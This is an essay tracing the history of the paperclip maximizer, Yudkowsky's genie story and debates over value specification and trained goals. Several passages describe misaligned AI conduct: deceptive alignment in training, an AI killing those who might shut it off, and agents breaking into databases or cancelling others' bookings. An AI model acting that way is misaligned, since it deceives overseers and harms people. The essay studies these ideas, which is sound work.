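Language models have since learned to understand requests, although nobody has built a superintelligence. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that people at MIRI should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than they had. His argument concerned what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and that people can consult. Understanding human values isn't enough to solve this problem, since an AI that understands them might still lie or say nothing when asked. Barnett stressed that he was not accusing people at MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand human values.

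Barnett's evidence that MIRI had considered this difficult includes a 2017 talk by Nate Soares. Soares showed Mickey Mouse as the sorcerer's apprentice and called the flood "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In a 2016 paper, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett proposed that people could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate value function. He left open how hard it would be to make an AI pursue that function.

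Yudkowsky replied in a comment under Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictive model and getting it into the AI's preferences. In his view, complexity matters because the preferences need to be complex. Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise.

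A third commenter tried to summarize the remaining dispute, and Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. It said that Yudkowsky sees human values as a small target that no one will hit by chance, while Barnett thinks a very short piece of code can now point to that target, because it only has to ask GPT what is good. Another commenter objected that equally short code could "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answered, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. A defender of Barnett replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, while a language model built into the system could share everything it knew. That reply addresses the practical drawbacks of the phone call, but the system would still need a reason to act on the answer.

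One participant suggested considering a goal's complexity relative to what the model already knows. Human values then take far fewer bits to specify, but so do other goals. Suppose it takes 60 bits to pick out human values inside a model and 40 to pick out "whatever gets high ratings", and that both goals earn the same reward in training. If each extra bit halves a goal's chance of emerging, the ratings goal is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. A better model that reduced the figures to 30 and 10 would leave the odds unchanged. Training that rewards the two goals differently would change them, but it requires people to recognise cases where high ratings and good outcomes diverge.

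Barnett's case is stronger on timing. A commenter told Yudkowsky that the dispute was about what weaker systems would understand before superintelligence, since nobody disputed what a superintelligence would understand. In 2010 Yudkowsky had written that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger acknowledged that neither of them had predicted that AI would become so good at language so early. If programmers can work with a system that understands "friendly" while it is still weak enough to correct, the first step of Bensinger's 2013 argument no longer holds. They do not have to define the word for the system, though they may still fail to make it care about being friendly.

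Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He called the central role of language models a small reason for optimism, and the opacity of deep learning a much larger reason for pessimism. He also said that no sane plan would put a model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction. He thought such goals were missing from the training data because they play no part in everyday life. Another commenter pointed out that people write about corrigibility, so the concept is in the data. This seems right, though again a model can know the concept without having the goal.

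Vojta Kovařík agreed with Yudkowsky about what the original argument had been, but thought that current models do care about people's preferences. The question for him was whether powerful systems would still care under much heavier optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) without adding external filters.

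A year later Barnett regretted his "careless" wording but not his conclusion. He now said he was arguing against a belief, common around 2015, that a general AI would follow a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend, which is a claim about their behavior as well as their understanding.

### What the 2007 story supports

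In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a signed preface to the original post. He complained that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have difficulty understanding human values. He wrote that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that its point is the algorithmic complexity of human values, which bears on what people would need to get an AI to want. The preface does not mention Barnett, who had disclaimed the view Yudkowsky was rejecting.

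The story mostly supports him. The pump has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand anything. The user specifies the goal with a photograph and a distance, and the pump delivers exactly that. Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky writes that a safe genie "must share the same values that led you to make the wish", which is a requirement about values rather than comprehension.

The preface is less convincing if it means that the post is not about AI. One reviewer of Barnett's post called this denial implausible and described the story as "a glorious parable about AI and genies". Other readers have pointed out that the 2007 text includes claims about intelligent genies, which cannot apply to a mindless pump. Its three kinds of genie differ partly in intelligence, and Yudkowsky warns that "at higher levels of genie intelligence" a genie would do something that no human would think of. He also wrote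 in *Lost Purposes* (November 2007) of people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI". The word "literally" makes the preface defensible, since a fable about a fox is also not literally about people.

The text also partly supports Barnett. Yudkowsky tells the user, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," which describes a failure of specification, or in later vocabulary, an outer alignment failure. This line and Soares's talk make it hard to argue that MIRI saw specification as a minor matter. But neither text contains a prediction that an advanced AI would be too stupid to understand a wish.

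### Measuring the gap

By 2026, companies were selling AI agents that could act on people's requests, and genies had become a way to describe existing products. In July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* proposed measuring the gap between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The name plays on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Their standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, because no request can list every exception. For example, someone who asks a friend to get them a coffee doesn't need to add that the friend shouldn't take one from a stranger.

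Muehlhauser and Helm's golem was defined by its literalness. A later version of the metaphor has two genies that fail in different ways. The "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, takes requests too literally, like an agent that deals with spam calls by changing your phone number. The "golem" genie delivers what you wanted but disregards the harm it does along the way, like an agent that books a sold-out flight by breaking into the airline's database. In 14 years or less, the meaning of "golem" had shifted from excessive literalness to disregard for side effects.

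Schneier and Raghavan describe how to build the test but give no formula. Testers would put agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody can do honestly. They would run the same model with different tools and degrees of freedom, since the software around a model affects what it can do. They would also judge agents by their worst behaviour and weight each failure by its harm. The weighting could reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent takes a bad shortcut in ten tasks out of 100, costing $10 each time, while another does so once and destroys data worth $50,000. The second agent fails a tenth as often but does 500 times as much damage. The testers would have to count completed work too, or an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

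Such a score would not distinguish misunderstanding from indifference. An agent that cancels your phone plan when you ask it to save money may not realise that you need a phone, or may realise it and cancel anyway. Schneier and Raghavan have used the genie image for both. In July they called AI genies "indifferent to the gap between what we tell them and what we mean". *AIs as Modern Genies*, which they published that September, said that AI was not yet skilled at grasping the unstated context of a request. In one of their cases, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Either description fits this case, and testers could learn more by also asking the same model whether the user would approve of the plan.

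### Out of the bottle

People who say that "the genie is out of the bottle" usually mean that something can't be undone. A reader of Schneier and Raghavan's July essay used the idiom when he joked about getting AI agents "back in the bottle". The idiom involves no wish, so the mistake is releasing the genie, whether it is literal, confused or indifferent. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies, and better instructions would not change that.

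The idiom keeps the worry about stopping in time, which is missing from Russell's version of the apprentice story. It also reverses the ending of the story it most resembles. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a jar and frees a jinni that threatens to kill him. He says he cannot believe that anything so large fitted inside, and when the jinni climbs back in to prove it, the fisherman replaces the stopper.

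## The paperclip maximizer in the early texts

In the earliest texts about the paperclip maximizer, nobody asks for paperclips, whereas a genie story starts with someone making a wish. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both used the image in 2003 without a factory owner or an order. Bostrom first placed the machine in a factory in his 2014 book.

### A remark on a mailing list

The earliest known mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, an email list that a futurist organisation started in the 1990s. He wrote that he would find hostile AIs less disturbing if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips".

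Yudkowsky did not explain how an AI would come by such a goal. His sentence applies equally whether a programmer typed the goal in, an owner ordered it, or it emerged by accident. He seems to have been bothered by how little else such a mind would contain.

### An arbitrary goal and a programmers' mistake

The first proper description came that summer, when Bostrom (2003) used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The first use was in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technology, one being that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He thought a superintelligence could be content to serve humanity, but could also have a goal that was "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would then resist any attempt to change that goal. This idea is the orthogonality thesis, which he wrote a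 paper on nine years later. He was claiming only that a mind could have such a goal, regardless of where the goal came from.

Bostrom explained the resistance by comparison with friendship, where someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not really a friend. As in Bensinger's later argument, an agent judges any change of goal by the goal it already has, so a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become benevolent. Bostrom offered the argument as reassurance, since it implies that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. He therefore recommended building one with a clearly identified top goal, although the same design would also make a bad goal permanent.

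Bostrom returns to the image when he discusses how developers could fail to make a superintelligence philanthropic. They might build it to serve only a select group. Or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the resulting superintelligence might turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". In this passage, the superintelligence builds the factories rather than working in one. Nobody asked it to make paperclips, and the programmers presumably wanted something quite different.

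Some readers classify this as an outer alignment failure because the mistake is in the design of the goal. That is reasonable, since Bostrom had in mind a goal that people write down, not one that emerges from training. But he didn't say what goal the programmers were trying to write, or how they ended up with paperclips instead. The cause might be a bad definition of human welfare or a bug in the code. A bug is hard to classify in the later vocabulary, which distinguishes what people specify from what a system learns.

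The paper also contains evidence that Bostrom did not mean the paperclips as a lesson about wording. He discussed wording separately and was fairly relaxed about it, because people could enlist the superintelligence "to help us determine the real intention of our request". He then warned against complacency about the superintelligence's top goal. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to help anyone clarify a request.

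Two sentences after the paperclips, Bostrom wrote that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence "because we might get it". The sentence in between describes a false utopia, a world that people might now judge desirable but that has lost something essential. The proverb fits that world much better than it fits the paperclip goal, which nobody wished for, but a hurried reader could easily apply it to both. So the paperclip maximizer and the genie's lesson about wishes already appeared close together in print in 2003, although Bostrom had not made them the same story.

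He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help with other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

### Paperclips without an introduction

By early 2004, Yudkowsky could use the image as a stock example. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), a 15 February message to SL4, a mailing list he had founded, he was debating with Keith Henson whether widely separated parts of one mind would come into conflict. Yudkowsky had argued that a mind bent on turning everything into paperclips could keep learning without such conflict, because new information would change how it pursued its goal but not the goal itself.

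Henson replied that such a mind might wonder what the paperclips were for. It could then make them out of plastic, or switch to report covers, which do the job better. It might even give up on holding papers together and use magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?"

Henson had given the paperclips a purpose, which makes it easy to imagine a customer for them. This would fit Gentner's argument that listeners fill the gaps in an analogy with what they know about its source. People know what paperclips are for, but they had to ignore that to understand Yudkowsky's point.

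His own wording doesn't clearly suggest an accident, though. He added that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds like advice to someone choosing a goal. In this exchange, the image illustrated how distant copies of an AI could coordinate, not how goals go wrong. Henson's better objection was that two distant copies with the same goal would still have different information, so two AIs trying to steer their galaxies clear of each other might dodge the same way, like pedestrians on a pavement. Yudkowsky's solution, which would work equally well for a benevolent AI, was for both to store an identical simple "reference mind", feed it only the information they shared, and follow the plan it produced.

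A chronology published online in 2026, partly compiled by a language model, dates the first discussion of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, four months after this message. The error is minor, but the same search found no mention of paperclips on either list before March 2003, and it could have missed earlier messages too.

### Tiny smiling faces

A related image has a better documented origin because the person it was aimed at kept the correspondence. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to build AI that valued human happiness. The AI would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. In May 2003, his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked the rival approach of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, which later became MIRI. Hibbard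 complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so wealthy organisations could define them to suit themselves.

Yudkowsky replied on 29 May that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy Hibbard's goal. He added that the AI would appear to work until it could replace people, or for as long as it calculated that it would lose the fight. Hibbard answered the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), that a truly intelligent mind would develop a richer idea of happiness. He gave the example of a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, then comes to value much more about her. He also said that he loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This describes human development well, but the two disagreed about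 whether every intelligent learner would develop the same way.

By 2006 the scenario featured molecular smiley faces instead of mannequins. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft paper that quoted a 2001 proposal by Hibbard, and Hibbard objected in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006). He thought the scenario assumed a system intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human being, and he wrote that "inconsistent assumptions can be used to demonstrate anything."

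Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people want. He imagined an AI trained on 15 labelled examples: three smiles marked "plus", and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". Later it encounters 18 new items, including two human smiles, three molecular smileys, and some galaxies and nanofactories. It can easily tell a smiley from a human smile. Logically, though, the training labels allow any of the $2^{18}$, or 262,144, ways of sorting the new items. Most of these would be too peculiar for a sensible learning method to choose, but two simple rules also fit the labels, one that accepts only human smiles and one that accepts smileys too.

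Hibbard answered that people agree about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to agree with them if it were rewarded for agreement. He also repudiated the "hard-wired" recognition of emotions from his 2001 paper, and now wanted the AI to keep learning it from people. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, arguing that if human agreement supplied the reward, the AI could make tiny molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

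Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know that a smiley isn't a person, but this doesn't settle what it would be rewarded for or what it would pursue. His revised proposal was still an improvement, since the learner would keep asking people, and they could correct it before it had spread smileys very far. Yudkowsky's reply to that proposal works only if the AI can take over the source of the corrections.

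The later terms "outer" and "inner" failure fit this dispute awkwardly. In Hibbard's 2001 design, the trained recogniser determines what the AI is rewarded for, so a recogniser that accepts smileys gives the AI a wrong objective, which is an outer failure. But the recogniser's own error resembles an inner failure, because it learns an unintended category from correct examples. Of the early texts, this exchange about smiles rather than paperclips comes closest to the idea of a goal that training produces by accident.

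Yudkowsky promised a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal. The phrase that lasted is "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces", which *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* quotes from Yudkowsky's 2008 paper. The two sides later drew closer, at least formally. Hibbard listed MIRI as one of his affiliations on the title page of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

### The factory in *Superintelligence*

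The popular version of the paperclip maximizer comes from a sentence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A blog's chapter summary, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 8* (2020), quotes it in full. An AI built to run a factory's production receives "the final goal of maximizing the manufacture of paperclips" and turns the Earth, then "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe", into paperclips. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes the second half of the sentence in the same words.

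By 2014, the arbitrary goal of the 2003 version had become an ordinary business goal, explained by the machine's job in a factory. The programmers' unspecified "big mistake" had become an instruction that a careless manager might really give. The expansion into space is much the same in both texts, except that the end product is factories in 2003 and paperclips in 2014. People who set the story in a factory are therefore following Bostrom's own book, whatever Yudkowsky had intended. But Bostrom also kept the older use in the same chapter, where a superintelligence with the final goal of making paperclips, and no factory, is an example of instrumental convergence.

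*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of this part of Bostrom's book, lists the paperclip AI under "infrastructure profusion", where a system pursuing some goal turns most of the available resources into infrastructure, at people's expense. Bostrom had a separate category, perverse instantiation, for stories about misunderstood orders.

Bostrom argued that asking for a fixed number of paperclips, say a million, would not solve the problem, because a reasonable AI would never be completely certain that it had succeeded. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and after finishing, the AI estimates a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted. Stopping then has an expected value of 0.999999. If a planet full of counting equipment would reduce the chance of error to one in a billion, building it would raise the expected value to 0.999999999. The AI would build it even for this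 tiny gain, because it places no value on any other use of the planet.

The argument depends on that last condition, which Bostrom acknowledged by exempting goals that penalise very wide-ranging effects. As with the machine that wanted exactly 15 widgets, a small penalty would be enough. A penalty of 0.00001 for seizing the planet is about ten times the most the AI could gain from recounting.

One member of the reading group proposed asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". If the AI couldn't understand the second half of the request, the commenter argued, there was no reason to think it would understand the first half. This argument is more persuasive for a machine that takes requests in English than for one whose goal somebody has to program, because a test for ten paperclips is much easier to write than a test for an undisturbed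 world. Another member wanted to "drop the paperclip maximizers already", because people settle for results that are good enough and a sensibly designed mind would do the same. Someone replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that a programmer writing a mind from scratch could give it a single goal. Both may be right, because a mind with a single goal could be possible without being a sensible design.

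### Who said it first

Yudkowsky has the earliest dated mention, but it predates Bostrom's by too little to show who had the idea first. Bostrom's conference ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and the paper was on his website by 5 August. He must have written it earlier, possibly before March. His reference list dates one of Yudkowsky's works to 2003, which suggests that he was still editing the paper that year. However, the copy on his website is "slightly revised", and he could have added the entry in that revision. The copy on PhilPapers has the same wording as the website copy in both paperclip passages.

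In 2018 the podcaster Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," he replied, but immediately added, "It could still be Bostrom," according to MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). Somebody had searched a mailing list's archives for him and found that, if the idea had started there, he was the first to say "paperclips". The 2026 chronology quotes his answer without the sentence about Bostrom, which makes his claim look firmer than it was.

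Bostrom credited nobody for the paperclip example, although he cited Yudkowsky in the same paper for an experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and for work on friendliness. That is slight evidence that he didn't think of the example as Yudkowsky's, but he may have felt that a passing example needed no citation. Either man could have borrowed it from the other, since *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names both among the list's notable members.

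An older version of the *Paperclip maximizer* entry on LessWrong's wiki credited Bostrom with having "first described" the image in 2003. The current version credits Yudkowsky with having "first mentioned" it on the Extropians list. On the present evidence, both are correct if "described" and "mentioned" are read literally.

Yudkowsky thinks there was an earlier message. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, and nobody is known to have done so. He remembered writing about losing control of an AI's utility function, which then turned out to be best satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. The March 2003 message mentions neither molecules nor loss of control. His reply to Hibbard that May mentions tiny manufactured objects but not paperclips, so he may have confused the two messages, though a lost message would explain his recollection just as well. If an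 earlier message is found, it will be much better evidence of what he first meant than anything he has said since 2018.

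## From molecular squiggles to a paperclip factory

In the familiar version of the paperclip story, the AI is following an order. In one online retelling, a man named John tells a superintelligent AI called Mary to get him as many paperclips as she can. She drains his bank account, opens factories, kills everyone who might switch her off and turns the stars into paperclips. In the same writer's second version, John asks for ten paperclips, or for a holiday in Bali, but Mary ignores him and makes mountains of paperclips because some quirk of her training left her wanting them.

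Better wording could have helped John only in the first version of the story. Yudkowsky's version is closer to the second, except that the AI's goal isn't paperclips as such. The AI acquired its goal by accident, and would best meet it by making tiny molecular shapes that look a little like paperclips and could equally be called "squiggles".

| | Factory version | Squiggle version |
|---|---|---|
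| Cause | Someone gives the AI a goal that leaves out everything else they care about | Training for one purpose produces a goal that nobody chose |
| Possible remedy | A better goal, a penalty for side effects, or a system that asks before it acts | Ways to control which goal training produces, and to check the result |
| Relevant evidence | Whether AI systems carry requests to absurd lengths | Whether systems that behaved well in training pursue something else in new conditions |

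If a model asked for paperclips orders one box and stops, that is evidence against the factory version, at least for that model. It is much weaker evidence against the squiggle version, since a system with an unrelated goal might also fill small orders correctly while people are watching and can still retrain it. A better test would be to change the conditions, as with the blue doors in the maze example, and see what the system pursues.

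In both versions, the machine can be intelligent in the ordinary sense. In MIRI's transcript of the 2018 podcast, Yudkowsky imagines a visitor from another dimension who pays our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would make a great many paperclips, but they would still grow food and do research. He argued that an agent that valued paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent.

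### Yudkowsky's corrections

Yudkowsky has objected to the factory version several times. On Arbital, an explanatory site he wrote for in the mid-2010s, he complained that the popular press had distorted the idea. He asked readers to imagine instead a research AI that failed to keep the utility function its makers thought it had, or one with "a poorly specified value learning rule". Either might get the most utility from a tiny string of atoms shaped like a paperclip.

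In February 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky told Sam Harris that a research lab would build the first general AI, and that nobody at Google was dumb enough to tell it to make paperclips. He said scriptwriters use such plots because a story needs conflict, and the conflict requires somebody to be stupid. He worried instead that it is technically hard to give an AI a particular goal, keep that goal in place and have the AI act on it. He used paperclips to stand for anything the AI did instead that was worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective".

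He returned to the subject on Twitter that December, describing an "utter alignment failure" that leaves a superintelligence with a seemingly "randomly-rolled" utility function. By October 2022 he was presenting the image as a point about inner alignment. When someone replied with the version about instructions, he called it "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and its lesson "false and not valuable", according to a post from the following January, *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*

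In all four accounts nobody wants paperclips, but the explanation of what went wrong becomes narrower. A poorly specified learning rule is an outer alignment failure in the 2019 vocabulary, while "utter" failure could have any cause. Only the last account is specifically about inner alignment, so the claim that "the paperclip maximizer was always about inner alignment" is narrower than the one Yudkowsky made on Arbital.

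His verdict on the rival lesson also seems too harsh. One commenter on the January 2023 post defended a version in which the danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. If an AI will do exactly what you say, you have to be extremely precise. Yudkowsky's own Outcome Pump has a similar problem. The lesson becomes false if people take it to mean that precise instructions would be enough.

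Another commenter wondered why Yudkowsky had let the misreading stand for a decade. He had corrected it during that time, but many other sources repeated the factory version. The post's author had met it in Bostrom's book, in the blog Wait But Why's introduction to AI risk and, with stamps in place of paperclips, in videos by the AI safety educator Rob Miles. The stamp example came from a blog post by Soares.

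### The renaming and the objections to it

LessWrong's editors tried to fix the problem by changing the name. In the revision history of *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the older text says that an AI of roughly human intelligence might begin by collecting paperclips or earning money to buy them. Raymond Arnold cut that sentence, which made sense because molecular squiggles can't be bought, and put squiggles into the definition. He also added a historical note stating as fact that the "originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure".

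In a smaller edit, Arnold reworded this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that this was the lesson. He also removed a claim that the idea first came up in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The new wording is more historically accurate. The squiggles were in the text by 5 April 2023, when Ryan Greenblatt made the next edit.

The conversion was incomplete. Further down, the April 2023 text still describes an AI that improves itself to make more paperclips, and classes paperclips as a very minor human "value". That description fits a factory's product, but a squiggle is meant to be something no human values.

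Several readers objected to the new name. One argued that an AI that overdoes a request for literal paperclips is a different idea from one that ends up wanting squiggles, so the name of the second can't be correct for the first. On this view, their common origin is "just etymology". That seems right as a point about language, since December takes its name from the Latin for ten but is the twelfth month. Another reader complained that the editors had retagged old posts and in effect erased the paperclip maximizer as most people knew it. A 2017 post about a paperclip-themed Halloween costume is now tagged "Squiggle Maximizer".

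The 2003 texts are too brief to establish that the metaphor came from Bostrom or that it described an outer alignment failure, though the same reader thought they suggested both.

Still, as a commenter on the January 2023 post pointed out, people who rightly dismiss the idea that anyone would build a paperclip maximizer may go on to dismiss AI risk altogether. Having two entries addresses this problem better than renaming one, and LessWrong now has two. The separate *Paperclip maximizer* page, imported from Arbital and edited by Yudkowsky and others, leaves open how the agent came to prefer paperclips.

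### Why a trained goal might end in squiggles

One critic of the renaming asked where anyone had made the case that squiggles were a likelier outcome than paperclips, or than anything else. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered one in July 2024. He called it the version of Yudkowsky's argument that he wished he had had in his head a few years earlier, without claiming that he or Yudkowsky endorsed it. It goes roughly as follows:

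1. As systems become more intelligent, they represent the world in more compressed ways.
2. The goals that are simplest to represent are ones that a system can score piece by piece and apply everywhere.
3. So as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will tend towards filling the universe with some small pattern.

The first step is about finding regularities. A system that recognises a cat can store "cat" and a few details in place of every pixel. The second step concerns goals that have a form like

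$$U=\sum_i u(v_i),$$

where $v_i$ is whatever a small region of space $i$ contains, and the same scoring rule $u$ applies to every region. A system could check a cubic nanometre for a squiggle. It couldn't check one for justice, which depends on how many people are related to each other. Limits add complexity too. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" sounds more modest than "as many as possible", but the system then needs to know what counts as a room, and whether the balcony is part of it.

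One objection to step 3 is that training would penalise an AI that started making squiggles. Ngo's answer is deceptive alignment, in which an AI that understands it is in training behaves well so that people will trust it later. An AI with almost any far-reaching goal would have this reason to behave well, so the reward would no longer favour one such goal over another. Any general pressure towards simplicity could then change the goal without changing the behaviour. On this account, an AI could start out with good goals and lose them without anyone noticing.

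Ngo also pointed to a human precedent. Hedonic utilitarians, who hold that only pleasure and suffering matter, sometimes talk of filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. They reached this idea by simplifying a messy set of values. A commenter replied that few philosophers accept this view. Ngo conceded to another commenter that most people who call themselves hedonic utilitarians aren't wholly committed to it, but he still found it striking that they cared about hedonium at all.

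The replies did more to weaken the link between steps 1 and 3. Some readers pointed out that good compression preserves what it compresses, so a compact description of a complicated goal should still describe that goal, just as a compressed recording of a symphony still plays the symphony. Ngo answered that he saw no clear line between an agent's goals and its beliefs, so he expected that pressure to simplify one would also simplify the other.

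Another reader observed that a dog seems to have more complex goals than a paramecium, and that the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems whose statements the reader couldn't follow. More intelligent creatures may represent each thing more compactly but represent many more things, so their goals could become more complex overall. This looks like the best objection, because Ngo's first step concerns how efficiently a system represents each thing, while his conclusion requires the whole goal to become simpler.

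A third reply was that compression need not favour anything microscopic. In image-recognition networks, the later layers hold highly compressed facts about large parts of the picture, such as whether it contains a dog.

Ngo's argument seems to work best for an AI whose goal has almost no effect on its behaviour during training. The argument is also hardest to test in that case, because nobody could tell from the AI's behaviour that its goal was changing.

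Commenting on Ngo's post, Yudkowsky wrote that it was unimportant whether the squiggles were small and simple, and that giant mechanical clocks would serve the argument equally well, so long as they had no value. He did think smallness was a natural guess. If each object scores one point, the most efficient way to score is to make each object as small as it can be and still count. A gram of steel makes about one ordinary paperclip, but at 100 iron atoms apiece it would make roughly $10^{20}$ molecular ones. The molecular ones could not hold papers together, which is one way to tell the two versions of the story apart.

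Ngo asked Yudkowsky for the odds that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles. Yudkowsky said perhaps one in four, but that he had never considered the question before and could be off by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Shifting the odds by two orders of magnitude gives a probability range of 0.3 to 97 percent. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if such an AI's goals were far more complicated than human ones. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the squiggles that give the LessWrong entry its new name.

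### An AI that wants a hundred things

The single goal is also a simplification. Yudkowsky has complained about critics who call the paperclip maximizer "monomaniacal", as if a wider range of interests would make it safe. He says people talked about an AI that wanted one thing because it is easier to explain, and that an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would be just as dangerous to us.

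His claim holds in a simple case. Suppose an AI controls 10,000 units of resources and values 100 things, none of which involves people. Each thing is worth the square root of the resources that go into it, so returns diminish. The AI's best score is $100\times\sqrt{100}=1{,}000$, with 100 units going to each thing. If it leaves 100 units for people to live on, it has 99 for each thing and scores about 995. An AI that wants only paperclips, valued the same way, scores 100 if it takes everything and about 99.5 if it spares the people. Sparing them lowers either AI's score by about half a percent, so the longer list of values makes no difference.

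A 101st item would make a difference if it were people living good lives. It would get about 99 units if it had the same weight as the others, but only about one unit if it had a tenth of that weight, because an item's share under this formula varies with the square of its weight. An AI that cared slightly about people might therefore leave them very little.

The example leaves out what an AI would lose by taking resources from people who resist. If a fight would lower either AI's score by more than half a percent, that AI would do better to leave those people alone, at least until it could fight with smaller losses.

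A longer list is also more likely to include something that involves people. If each item independently has probability $p$ of doing so, the chance that at least one of $n$ items does is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a hundred items, that chance is about 63 percent if $p$ is 1 percent, but only about one in ten million if $p$ is one in a billion. So the length of the list matters unless $p$ is tiny, and Yudkowsky thinks $p$ is tiny. He compares language models trained on human text to monkeys that type with the letter patterns of English. Such monkeys are vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys that type at random, but they still won't produce it.

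The comparison illustrates how $p$ could rise a great deal and stay tiny, but it isn't evidence that $p$ is tiny. Whether it is depends on the older dispute over whether training can get human values into an AI's preferences as well as its knowledge.

Yudkowsky's reply to the word "monomaniacal" is more persuasive. He imagines a being that cares only about heaps containing a prime number of dust specks. To that being, people would seem obsessed with human concerns, because none of their many interests is a prime heap. Soares has also clarified that he did not mean a real AI would be neatly organised around one objective. He expected the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" that would sort itself out over time.

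### Companies, feeds and a game

In late 2017 several people identified the maximizer with the corporation. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries that improves itself until it covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought corporations were already machines of this kind, pursuing a target without the insight to question it. In his view, technology billionaires who feared superintelligence had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Stross had a similar idea, which timboucher.ca sums up as corporations being "slow-motion AIs".

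Chiang argues that companies behave like maximizers, which is often a fair description, and that the fear of AI is a projection. Projection would explain why some people hold the fear, but it would not show whether they are right. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied with a comparison to fusion power. Fusion plants would resemble stars for good physical reasons, but nobody should conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that people will never build any.

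The image no longer illustrates either kind of alignment failure when it is applied to companies. If a company delivers the profit its shareholders want, it is doing what its owners intend, and the harm falls on other people. Better control over the company's goal would not help those people, though a law might. Stross's word "slow" also matters because, unlike the machines Wiener worried about, a company usually takes years to do its damage and needs staff and customers the whole time.

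Social media feeds fit the image in a different way. A feed that ranks posts by how long they hold people's attention will put an angry rumour that holds the average reader for 40 seconds above an accurate correction that holds them for 30, however much more useful the correction is. If the managers chose viewing time as a stand-in for user satisfaction, this is the factory version, with a badly chosen measure. If they wanted viewing time itself, the feed is working as intended. It would resemble the squiggle version only if it had learned to pursue something other than viewing time, and the managers would presumably notice the effect on revenue.

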